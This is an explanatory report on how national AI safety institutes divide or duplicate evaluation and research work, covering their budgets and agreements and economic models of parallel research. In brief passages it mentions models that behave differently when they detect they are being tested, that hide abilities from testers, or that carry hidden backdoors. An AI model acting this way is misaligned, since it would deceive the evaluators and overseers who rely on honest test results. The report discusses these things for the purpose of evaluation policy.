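# Specialization or redundancy in publicly funded AI safety research

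## What are the public AI safety bodies, and what would dividing their work mean?

In late 2023 governments began to set up public bodies that test the most advanced AI systems and study how to make them safe. Nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union now cooperate through an international network of such bodies. People in the field call these bodies AI safety institutes, or simply institutes, although official names vary and some governments gave the job to an existing agency or research centre.

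The institutes face many of the same problems. A handful of companies make the most capable models and people use them everywhere, so officials in London, Tokyo and Ottawa want to know similar things, such as whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network or whether its safeguards hold up against a determined user. Each institute could take some of these problems and rely on the others for the rest. Or two or three institutes could deliberately work on the same problem, so that one team has a chance of catching another's mistake.

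### What an institute is

The UK, the US and Japan set up the first institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate it. The British institute is the best documented. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute will not designate any AI system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Its influence therefore depends on its findings and who it shares them with.

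Public AI safety institutes generally need the developer's consent for pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before the public can use it). The main exception is the European AI Office, which represents the EU among the institutes. It can request information from companies and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024).

The institutes also belong to different parts of the state. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the American institute in a standards agency, the Singaporean one in a university and the South Korean one in a government-funded research organisation. At that point, Kenya and Australia had not made clear whether they would create an institute.

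### From Bletchley to the Network

The idea of a public AI safety body came from Britain, where the government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) that November. It launched the institute at a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), companies had until then normally briefed officials about the risks of their models, but at Bletchley they committed to independent testing. The US announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Singapore, Canada and the EU made similar moves, and observers began to talk about a "Bletchley effect".

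At a second summit, in Seoul, leaders from ten countries and the EU endorsed a plan for a network of institutes on 21 May 2024, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The institutes first met as a group in San Francisco that November, where the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted its mission statement. By then Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU's seat.

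At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members also narrowed their stated joint priorities, from research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries in 2024 to the science of measuring and evaluating AI.

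### What the institutes do

Most of their work starts from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the Network's first joint guide, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers present to a model. In a hacking evaluation, the model might have to break into a series of deliberately vulnerable computers. Testers have to decide what to measure, find or write tasks that measure it, score the answers and read the transcripts for signs that the model misunderstood the task or cheated. They also have to do elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the level of performance they want to measure, because a poor prompt can hide what a model is able to do.

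Some evaluations measure a model's capabilities, and others measure its propensities, or how likely it is to behave in certain ways. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards to see whether they fail. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only internet search.

A second kind of work is research on making models safe. On its website, AISI lists alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned) among its research areas. Institutes also contribute to standards and write guidance, such as the US institute's 2024 draft advice to developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models. Some institutes also fund outside research. AISI, for example, runs a grant programme alongside its in-house work.

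These activities have different requirements. Safety research and grants need money and good people. Testing an unreleased model also needs a company's permission, and testing it for national security risks needs secret information too, which is why the UK government argued in 2023 that only governments could run such tests. An institute can therefore be well placed to do one kind of work but unable to do another, however much money it has.

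### One question, three institutes

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and three governments want to know how much it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Call their institutes A, B and C.

Under *specialization*, each institute takes a different research area and relies on the others for the rest. A studies cyberattacks, B studies biological weapons and C studies loss of control. Each subject gets a full team, and A's staff build up experience that no one else has. B's and C's governments learn about the model's cyber risk from A's report, so if A underestimates that risk, all three governments will too.

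Under *redundancy*, two or more institutes deliberately work on the same question so that one can check or replace another. A and B both study the cyber risk separately, then compare answers. If the answers differ, either at least one is wrong or the two teams measured different things, and both have a reason to find out which. If A loses access to the model, B can carry on. The drawback is that B's people are no longer working on biology.

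*Duplication* is overlap that nobody planned and that adds no check. For example, A and C both download the same public collection of hacking puzzles, run it with the same software at the default settings, and learn of each other's work only when they publish. Their governments learn very little from the matching scores, because a flaw in the puzzles would have affected both. In redundant work, the second result could expose an error in the first. An auditor who only counts projects would miss this difference, because both cases have two teams working on one question. Accidental overlap can sometimes provide a check if the methods happen to differ, so it is not always waste.

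Institutes use *parallel approaches* when they apply different methods to the same problem at the same time, usually because nobody knows which will work. Institute A has the model attack a simulated company network on its own. B recruits novices, gives half of them the model and half an ordinary search engine, and compares how far each group gets. C asks professional security testers to judge the model's attack plans. A serious risk found by all three is hard to dismiss, but conflicting results are hard to interpret, since a model may be poor at attacking alone and still useful to a beginner.

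*Replication* usually happens after A publishes a result. A different team at B repeats the study from A's description to see whether the result holds. This can expose a coding error, a lucky run or an undocumented choice. It is much less useful for checking whether A picked sensible tasks, because B uses the same ones.

Specialization and redundancy overlap a little. An institute can provide redundancy by replicating another institute's study or by investigating the same question with its own method, and the two approaches catch different mistakes.

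### Dividing areas and dividing models

Dividing the work can mean deciding who covers which research area or who tests which model, and discussions often conflate the two. Variengien and Martinet suggested that countries might one day divide labour along "geographical or thematic" lines, which could cover both.

If the work is divided by area, institutes A, B and C can all test the same model, each for a different danger. If it is divided by model, A might test American models, B European ones and C Asian ones, each for every danger. Dividing by model saves less, because governments must pay for a cyber team, a biology team and so on at all three institutes, each with its own methods. Even so, no institute checks another's results unless they agree to test at least one model in common.

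Governments leaned early towards dividing the work by model. In the chair's statement from Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised a growing role for themselves in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries. They added that this did not reduce the responsibilities of governments in whose countries people use the models. A strict home-country rule would give nearly all the work to the US institute, since almost all frontier companies are American. CSIS noted the same of the firms that the EU's strictest rules would reach. AISI has not confined itself to British models, and reports pre-deployment access to leading models.

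A division by model also works only if the institutes share their results. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that sharing results would keep every member informed even if only some had access, and would limit duplicated effort. But companies may be less willing to give an institute access if they know that its findings will circulate, and governments may hold back findings that touch on national security. Their example was a model's ability to assist with cyberattacks, which B and C would be relying on A to report.

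### Waste, or a single point of failure

People who favour dividing the work worry first about waste. CSIS listed "de-duplicating research" among the possible benefits of a network because it saves time, capacity and money, and advised members against spreading finite resources thinly over every area of AI safety. The members vary in size, and even the better-established institutes typically had only 20 to 30 staff in 2024. Adan and colleagues thought it might be wasteful duplication for every country to create its own institute just to join the network. If three small teams all study hacking, a danger that none of them studies may go unnoticed.

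The case for overlap begins with the reason the institutes exist. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and the UK government objected that nobody outside could verify the results. Specialization among institutes recreates a milder version of that problem. If only A studies cyberattacks, B's and C's governments must trust A's results without independent checks. A has no product to sell, which removes the worst of the companies' conflict of interest, but it can still make mistakes.

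These mistakes are easy to make, and some are hard for an institute to notice in its own work. NAAIMES warns evaluators that a model may find the answers online, or may behave differently when it picks up cues that someone is testing it. A provider may also serve a weakened version of the model without anyone noticing. To catch this last problem, NAAIMES advises comparing scores with the developer's own figures or other published evaluations, and investigating any large gap. An institute can do this only if somebody else has published a comparable result.

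The other worry is that an institute may change course or close. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a new brief covering guidelines on the security of AI systems and help for industry with voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that CAISI will use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests". That announcement doesn't suggest that CAISI dropped research that others relied on. But the new brief shows how quickly a government can redirect its institute, and a partner that had left a whole field to the Americans would have had no say in the decision.

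How much each worry should count depends on how often one institute gets an answer wrong, whether a second institute would make the same mistake, and how much each neglected area matters, all of which researchers can study.

### What the members have agreed

The founding documents leave open whether the public bodies should specialize or replicate each other's work. In the Seoul Statement, the signatories promised to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, and complementarity suggests specialization. But they also called for a "reproducible" body of evidence, which suggests replication, and said they would coordinate both to "maximise efficiency" and to make their results more rigorous. Neither the Seoul Statement nor the San Francisco mission statement assigns tasks to anyone, and most of the promises in the San Francisco statement include the words "as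 appropriate" or "where appropriate".

Later texts follow the same pattern. In February 2026 the members agreed, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for others to replicate the results. They left open what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are short. On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine AI companies signed a declaration in Paris, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories recognised that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable, and promised a shared public repository that could hold test protocols and results. They did not settle who should fill it or with which tests.

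The members have divided some work on a small scale. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, July 2026) reported that three institutes had each written about a different unsolved problem. Singapore's wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than bare models, Canada's about what evaluators should publish and withhold, and France's about setting priorities when resources are limited. These were short essays on method, and no government had to base a decision on another's findings.

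## How much do the institutes overlap today, and what has been proposed?

The institutes' stated plans are much the same. In 2024 CSIS sorted the plans in their public statements into nine functions and found that most institutes intended to take on the same seven, including technical research, testing AI systems, building evaluation tools and writing guidelines. Only the European AI Office also planned to investigate breaches of the law.

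The institutes still have similar remits, but they now differ widely in money, staff and legal power. An institute with a handful of evaluators can check a larger partner's work on one or two questions, but it can't cover everything the partner does.

### Three large bodies with different strengths

In 2024 CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year, more than six times the typical member's. The institute, AISI, now puts it at £66 million and has more than 100 technical staff. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is nearly two years' budget, but the yearly increase depends on how many years the money has to cover.

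The American centre has a similarly broad remit but far less money. In 2026 it changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a temporary loan from another government fund brought the centre's funding for the 2026 financial year to about $15 million.

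The US administration wants to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimated that about $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and baseline standards, and that the centre would need at least $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

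The European AI Office has more legal power than AISI but fewer people working on AI safety. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, get access to the models and order changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, though a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That is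 roughly the size of the whole office today.

AISI and the Commission's AI Office could help each other a good deal, because the Commission can insist on seeing a model that a company might keep from AISI, and AISI has more people who know how to test one. But companies will hand over models and documents to the Commission for enforcement, and would probably object if it passed any of them to a government outside the EU.

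### The members side by side

The figures below for several of the smaller members are out of date. They come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The think tank could not establish what Japan and France were spending. The entries on these members' legal powers are based on a CSIS review from the same year.

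| Member and body | Power over AI companies | Money and staff | Main work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | None; companies agree to give access | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | Cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence, societal resilience | AISI; HM Treasury |
| US: CAISSI | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan spread over 2025–26 | Evaluations for national security risks, tests of foreign models, standards | ABC News; Institute for Progress |
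| EU: European AI Office | Can demand information and model access, order changes and impose fines | 140 staff, 40 of them on AI safety; €46.5m at set-up | Enforcing the AI Act, evaluating models for systemic risk, codes of practice | Wilson Sonsini; Agence Europe; Centre for Future Generations |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | None | Funding unclear in 2024 | Designing evaluations, research on possible standards | Centre for Future Generations |
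| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | None | S$50m set-up grant in 2022 | Testing, safe design of models, tracing AI-made content | Centre for Future Generations |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | None | C$50m for 2024–29 | Safety research, what evaluators should disclose | Centre for Future Generations; AISI |
| France: INESIA | None | Funding unclear in 2024 | New evaluations and the infrastructure to run them | Centre for Future Generations; AISI |
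| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | None | Part of a state-funded research organisation | Research and evaluation | CSIS |
| Australia | None | No institute in 2024; the government announced one in November 2025 | Still taking shape | CSIS for 2024 |
| Kenya | None | No institute in 2024 | Takes part in the Network's joint work | CSIS |

India and China are outside the Network. India announced an institute in January 2025, built around a group of universities and research centres. In February 2025, several Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China abroad much as an institute would. Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that particular Chinese researchers or university centres could join the Network as associates or observers, because its members might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. Without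 such a link, Chinese and Network teams may study the same dangers and learn of each other's results only through publication.

The overlap is clearest in work on cyberattacks. AISI lists cyber misuse among its research areas, and the Institute for Progress includes cyber risks in the core evaluations that even a poorly funded American centre should run. The AI Office tests models for what EU law calls systemic risk, which includes large-scale hacking. So at least three of the members have reason to test the same few models for the same risk.

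In other areas, the big institutes' work has diverged. The American centre looks for hidden backdoors and propaganda in Chinese models, which is not among AISI's listed research areas. AISI studies how AI could shift people's opinions and how society could adapt to it, neither of which is among the tasks the Institute for Progress costed for the American centre. This split follows from what each government worries about, not from any negotiation.

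Since the American centre stopped publishing, outsiders cannot tell how much of its work repeats AISI's, though the two may still exchange results in private. Smaller members that rely on public reports have lost one of their two main sources on the same models, so they can no longer see when those sources disagree.

### The division that has grown up without a treaty

Some division of labour has appeared, most visibly in tools and texts that one country produces and the others use. AISI built Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Singapore's authorities built a similar toolkit called Moonshot and wrote a starter kit for companies that test their own AI applications. The US standards agency NIST wrote NIST AI 800-2, the guidance document on automated evaluations on which the Network based its first joint guide in July 2026.

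Sharing tools saves the institutes a great deal of effort, because evaluation software is slow to write and there is little point in having ten versions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes already use the evaluation tool Inspect, as do American evaluators. But if Inspect scored some type of answer wrongly, all of them could make the same error.

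The joint guide covers less ground than its title might suggest. NAAIMES limited it to automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it leaves aside how to build new ones and how to interpret the results. It also excludes:

- attacks on a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools
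- assessments that need a specialist's judgement
- tests of a model's propensities
- human uplift studies

The members have no common guide yet for these tests, which bear most directly on whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Two institutes that both study bioweapons risk may well be using different methods. This would help them catch each other's mistakes but make it harder for one to rely on the other's results. The Network plans to address agents next.

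The three July 2026 essays on open problems in evaluation show a looser division of work. Singapore's essay is about testing whole AI systems, such as a customer-service assistant with its own instructions, data and tools. It covers how to pick the relevant risks, build a realistic setting, and judge both the outcome and the steps that led to it. The topic suits Singapore, which had already written its starter kit for testing applications.

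Canada's essay argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, except for material that could do harm or spoil later tests, such as chemical, biological and hacking datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. A second institute would need this material to repeat a dangerous-capability test. Under Canada's rule it would have to get the material privately from the first institute, so replication would depend on trust between the governments involved.

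INESIA, the French institute, recommends that evaluators with limited resources start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change the next step. It suggests beginning with tests that need few resources and going deeper only where those turn up a signal. INESIA was writing about single evaluations, but the same question could help institutes decide when to repeat each other's tests. If institute A has found that a model is of no use to hackers, a repeat by institute B is worthwhile if a different result would lead some government to act. Otherwise, B's staff time is better spent on other work.

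### Public money for outside research

Institutes can share grant-making more easily than testing. AISI has more than £15 million to fund outside work. One of its main programmes is the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research launched in July 2025. Its backers included the Canadian institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

When several funders fund one competition together, the same reviewers see all the proposals, so they can spot two teams offering the same project and decide whether they want both. Separate national competitions could easily pay for the same work twice without anyone noticing. But in a joint competition, a single panel decides, by its own taste, what gets funded in several countries. Company money also raises a question about conflicts of interest, since Anthropic, one of the funders, makes models that AISI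 tests.

The British government is also bringing companies into its biology work. In October 2026 it announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be separate from AISI and use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI's job is instead to find out what the models can do, but both will need biologists who understand AI, and there aren't many of them.

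In the United States, the Institute for Progress has backed a bill to create a foundation for NIST. The foundation would let companies and philanthropies pay for things that the American centre struggles to fund, such as large fellowship programmes.

### Proposals to divide the work

In 2024, CSIS asked whether member institutes would specialize or share responsibilities equally. It advised against assigning fixed roles then, because most institutes were only months old and some did not yet exist. By default, members shared responsibilities equally, which CSIS thought was good for participation and accountability but costly. It also worried about a structure that required every member to run its own project before it was ready.

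CSIS suggested dividing the work by comparative advantage. It named the US, the UK and Singapore as the members most able to contribute, and they would do more. Newer participants such as Kenya and Australia would contribute in narrower ways, and roles could change as institutes matured. This mostly ranks members by capacity and leaves open which should study hacking and which should study biology. CSIS also treated the American institute as one of the strongest. Had the members given that institute sole charge of a subject in 2024, they would now depend on a centre with no permanent head and no public reports, so the advice to wait has held up better than the ranking.

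Adan and colleagues instead asked which work the Network should do jointly. They favoured work that is urgent, fits the institutes' technical skills and benefits from several of them taking part, and they thought evaluations qualified. They recognised that sharing the results might make companies warier of giving access, and suggested a formal channel with secure procedures for passing on technical details and perhaps a central clearing house.

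They also thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best kept among institutes that already share intelligence and can protect it. Four members of the Network, the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. If other members can't see how a bioweapons test works, they can't judge how far to trust the result. Specialization on the most dangerous subjects might then be realistic for those four members but much harder for the other six.

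The Centre for Future Generations proposed dividing the work by function. It argued that the European AI Office was an awkward fit as a safety institute because its main job was to enforce the law and it had been slow to hire a head of AI safety and a chief scientist. The centre suggested that the office focus on regulation and leave research on risks to a new body, possibly a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. The office has since gained its enforcement powers, which strengthens the case for keeping it focused on regulation. But a regulator that leaves all its testing to others may find it hard to question a company's own figures.

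The newest proposal covers only Britain. In November 2026, soon after AISI had briefly lost its early access to American models, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that AISI has much to offer besides testing models before release and should concentrate on work where it adds something unique. They named AI verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions as neglected areas. They thought AISI was well placed to be an honest broker on such topics because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

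Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warned AISI against becoming a research funder, since that could overstretch its technical staff. Reviewing proposals does take experts' time, but grants are one of the few things AISI can do without any company's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri saw AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill as the danger, so a modest grant programme seems a sensible way to guard against it.

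### Who defends overlap?

Few people have argued outright that institutes should repeat one another's work. CSIS came close when it saw the overlap in members' functions as a strong basis for cooperation and advised them to begin joint work where their functions, capacity and expertise overlapped most. This advice is practical, because two teams can compare methods only if both know the subject. But it is in tension with CSIS's wish to remove duplicated research, since members would have little to compare if the network removed all of it.

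A smaller reason for overlap comes from NAAIMES, whose guide advises evaluators to consider, when choosing a test, whether others have already reported results on it. An evaluator who follows this advice will sometimes pick a test because someone else has run it.

The Institute for Progress makes the clearest case for repeating tests, though in a footnote about companies. Its budget for the American centre sets aside few staff for measuring general capabilities because AI companies already do this well. It still wants the centre to run and review such evaluations, partly so that someone independent has done so. This argument applies only partly to a second institute repeating the first one's test, because the first government test already removes the company's interest from the result. A second test can still reveal a bad prompt, a scoring error or a finding played down for political reasons.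 How often it would do so depends on how differently the second team works.

Governments may also fund overlapping work to reduce their dependence on other countries, rather than for scientific reasons. HM Treasury gave this aim for its wider AI package when it announced the money for AISI and the Biosecurity Lab. A government with this aim will want its own staff to be able to test a model for hacking risk, however good its ally's report is. If several governments act on this aim, their institutes will keep overlapping on national security subjects, whether or not they have agreed to check one another's results.

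## When does it pay to split researchers between rival approaches?

Institutes that study the same danger can all use the method that looks best, or some can try one that looks less promising. Philosophers of science study this choice as part of the division of cognitive labour, the way a scientific community spreads its members over problems and methods. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of it since the late 1950s. In many of these models, the community does better if a minority works on the approach that nearly everyone thinks is worse. Researchers split up this way on their own in some models but not in others.

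### Kitcher's molecule

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can work it out from X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building could have found it.

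Each chemist made a sensible choice, but they all chose the same method. Kitcher compares the split of researchers that results from individually sensible choices with the "community optimum", the split that gives the best chance that somebody finds the answer.

The two differ because of diminishing returns. Kitcher gives each method a return function (other writers call it a success function), which is the chance that the method succeeds if n people work on it. The chance is zero if nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling, p, the method's chance with unlimited labour. One formula with this shape is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. The first worker adds the most and each later one adds less. When the X-ray group is large, one more member adds almost nothing, but the same person could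 make a real difference to the model-builders.

Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can succeed. If N people are available, the best number to put on the better method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of the better and the worse method and ln is the natural logarithm. This amounts to starting from an even split and moving some people to the better method, with more of them moving if its lead is large. Splitting pays as long as ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. So it pays when there are many researchers, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when neither method is far ahead.

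Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of researchers before they make progress. If less than half the workforce is enough to bring either method to its maximum chance of success, the community should staff both. If a single method would need everyone, they should all work on the better one.

Kitcher chose his formulas for convenience, but other work also supports diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the returns to research are roughly logarithmic over a wide middle range. On a logarithmic curve, going from five researchers to ten adds as much as going from fifty to a hundred.

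Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if the geophysicists had the better arguments at the time.

### Ten teams, two approaches

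In this example with invented numbers, ten teams are looking for a reliable way to detect that an AI model is hiding an ability from its testers. Approach A is to examine the model's internal workings, and approach B is to look for telltale patterns in its behaviour. If n teams work on A, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/3)). If n teams work on B, it succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/3)), so B is half as likely to succeed as A with the same number of teams. The two are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of success.

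| Teams on A and B | Chance A works | Chance B works | Chance at least one works | Credit per A team | Credit per B team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 57.9% | 0% | 57.9% | 5.8% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 57.0% | 8.5% | 60.7% | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| 8 and 2 | 55.8% | 14.6% | 62.3% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| 7 and 3 | 54.2% | 19.0% | 62.9% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 6 and 4 | 51.9% | 22.1% | 62.5% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| 5 and 5 | 48.7% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

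With all ten teams on A, the chance of success is 58 percent. The tenth team adds less than one percentage point to that, but on B it would have an 8.5 percent chance of succeeding by itself. The best split is seven teams on A and three on B, which gives a 63 percent chance of success.

If each team only wants to work on the approach that is more likely to succeed, no team will leave A for B, because A has a 58 percent chance of success and a team working alone on B would have an 8.5 percent chance.

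The last two columns show what happens if teams want credit. Each approach that works brings one prize, which the teams on it share equally. With all ten teams on A, each can expect 5.8 percent of a prize, so one team moves to B, where it can expect more, and a second follows for the same reason. A third would lower its expected credit from 7.0 to 6.3 percent by moving, so the teams settle at eight on A and two on B. The chance of success is then 0.62, almost as high as with the best split.

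Splitting raises the chance of success by only five percentage points here, and the gain depends on how the two approaches are related. If at most one of them can work, as Kitcher assumed, the best split is six and four, and the chance of success is 74 percent. If B can work only where A would have worked too, B adds nothing and all ten teams should stay on A. With four or fewer teams, the best plan in this example is to put them all on A.

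### Credit for coming first

Kitcher made a similar argument about credit by imagining a neighbouring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists" who care only about winning a prize for the molecule. Some leave the crowded method for the other because fewer people there would share the prize. If both methods respond quickly to effort, the chemists divide roughly in proportion to the ceilings, so a method with twice the promise attracts about twice as many people. The selfish chemists can then do better as a group than the high-minded ones.

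In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens applied this idea to the priority rule. Under this custom, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit and the others get little or nothing, which seems unfair to a team that finishes a week late. Strevens explained the rule as a way of getting researchers to spread themselves over projects so that society benefits as much as possible. He argued that it works best where any success after the first adds little.

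Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. According to Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, he concluded that the priority rule brings scientists close to the best distribution.

The economists Dasgupta and Maskin had been less optimistic in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987). They agreed that working on several projects at once need not be wasteful, because nobody knows which will succeed, but they found that competing teams choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two teams each pick a project from a range. Projects close to each other in the range tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner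 takes the whole reward.

When a team chooses an approach less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the team fails. Society benefits from this but the team doesn't, so the team chooses an approach too similar to its rival's. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

The ten teams behave the same way if there is only one prize. Suppose the teams on the winning approach share the prize, and each approach is equally likely to succeed first when both work. The teams now settle with nine on A and one on B, which gives a 61 percent chance of success. If one more team moved to B, the overall chance would rise to 62 percent, but that team's expected share of the prize would fall from 6.1 to 5.3 percent. *On the Direction of Innovation*, an economics paper on research races, describes the general problem that someone who joins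 a race gains partly at the expense of those already in it.

The strength of this bias depends on the assumptions. Dasgupta and Maskin note that if unusual projects cost no more than ordinary ones, both teams would choose the most different projects available, as society would want. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) found in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* that in a similar winner-take-all contest, neither firms nor society had an inherent preference about how correlated the projects' results were. So competition for credit usually leads some researchers to try other approaches, but economists disagree about whether enough do.

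### Nelson's fighter planes

Kitcher's model fixes the number of researchers, whereas the economist Richard Nelson asked how many approaches a single buyer should pay for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects when the Air Force wants a large technical advance and is very unsure which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

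Nelson illustrated this with fighter planes in a 1961 article, and Scherer works through the numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of being a good design. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to develop, and any other takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build one prototype or several, and it then develops a good design if it has found one.

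| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months |
| Two at the same time | $88m | 50.8 months |
| Three at the same time | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months |

In Nelson's example, building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 percent, which saves an average of $12 million later. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, building three is better still. Nelson concluded that people should be slow to call independent and competing efforts wasteful.

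The last row comes from Scherer, who pointed out that Nelson had ignored the option of building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first does poorly. That is the cheapest plan but also the slowest, so parallel work mostly saves time, and it is worth the extra money when an early answer is valuable. In Scherer's calculations, running trials in two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little.

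US officials on the wartime atomic bomb project could easily have chosen wrong if they had backed only the leading method at any one time. They first backed five ways of producing the bomb's material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and kept four of them going into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved unworkable and officials cancelled its plant within a year.

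Scherer also warns that parallel trials are less useful if they tend to succeed or fail together, as when an organisation launches many trials but favours the same broad technical approach in all of them. This is an argument for having more than one institution choose the approaches. Similarly, Letina (2016) found in *The road not taken* that a merger between companies reduces duplicated research but also the variety of projects.

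### What researchers would have to know

The main criticism of the Kitcher and Strevens models is that their scientists know too much. Muldoon and Weisberg pointed out that each scientist has to know what everyone else is working on and how likely each project is to succeed with any given number of workers. They doubted that scientists in most fields know either of these things, so they built computer simulations to see what happens without this knowledge.

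In one set of simulations, Muldoon and Weisberg had 500 scientists choose between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, one of which was harder and needed more people. When every scientist could see everyone else's choice, many chose the harder project, as Strevens had found. Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how far each scientist could see. At about half the distance needed to see everyone, most scientists chose the easier project, which was a serious misallocation. At less than a third of the full distance, nobody worked on the harder project.

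Muldoon and Weisberg say the distance at which this happens depends on how densely packed the scientists are, since a small sample of a dense group is more representative. They also accept that people in a small, close-knit field may well know what everyone is doing, and give the search for the structure of DNA as an example.

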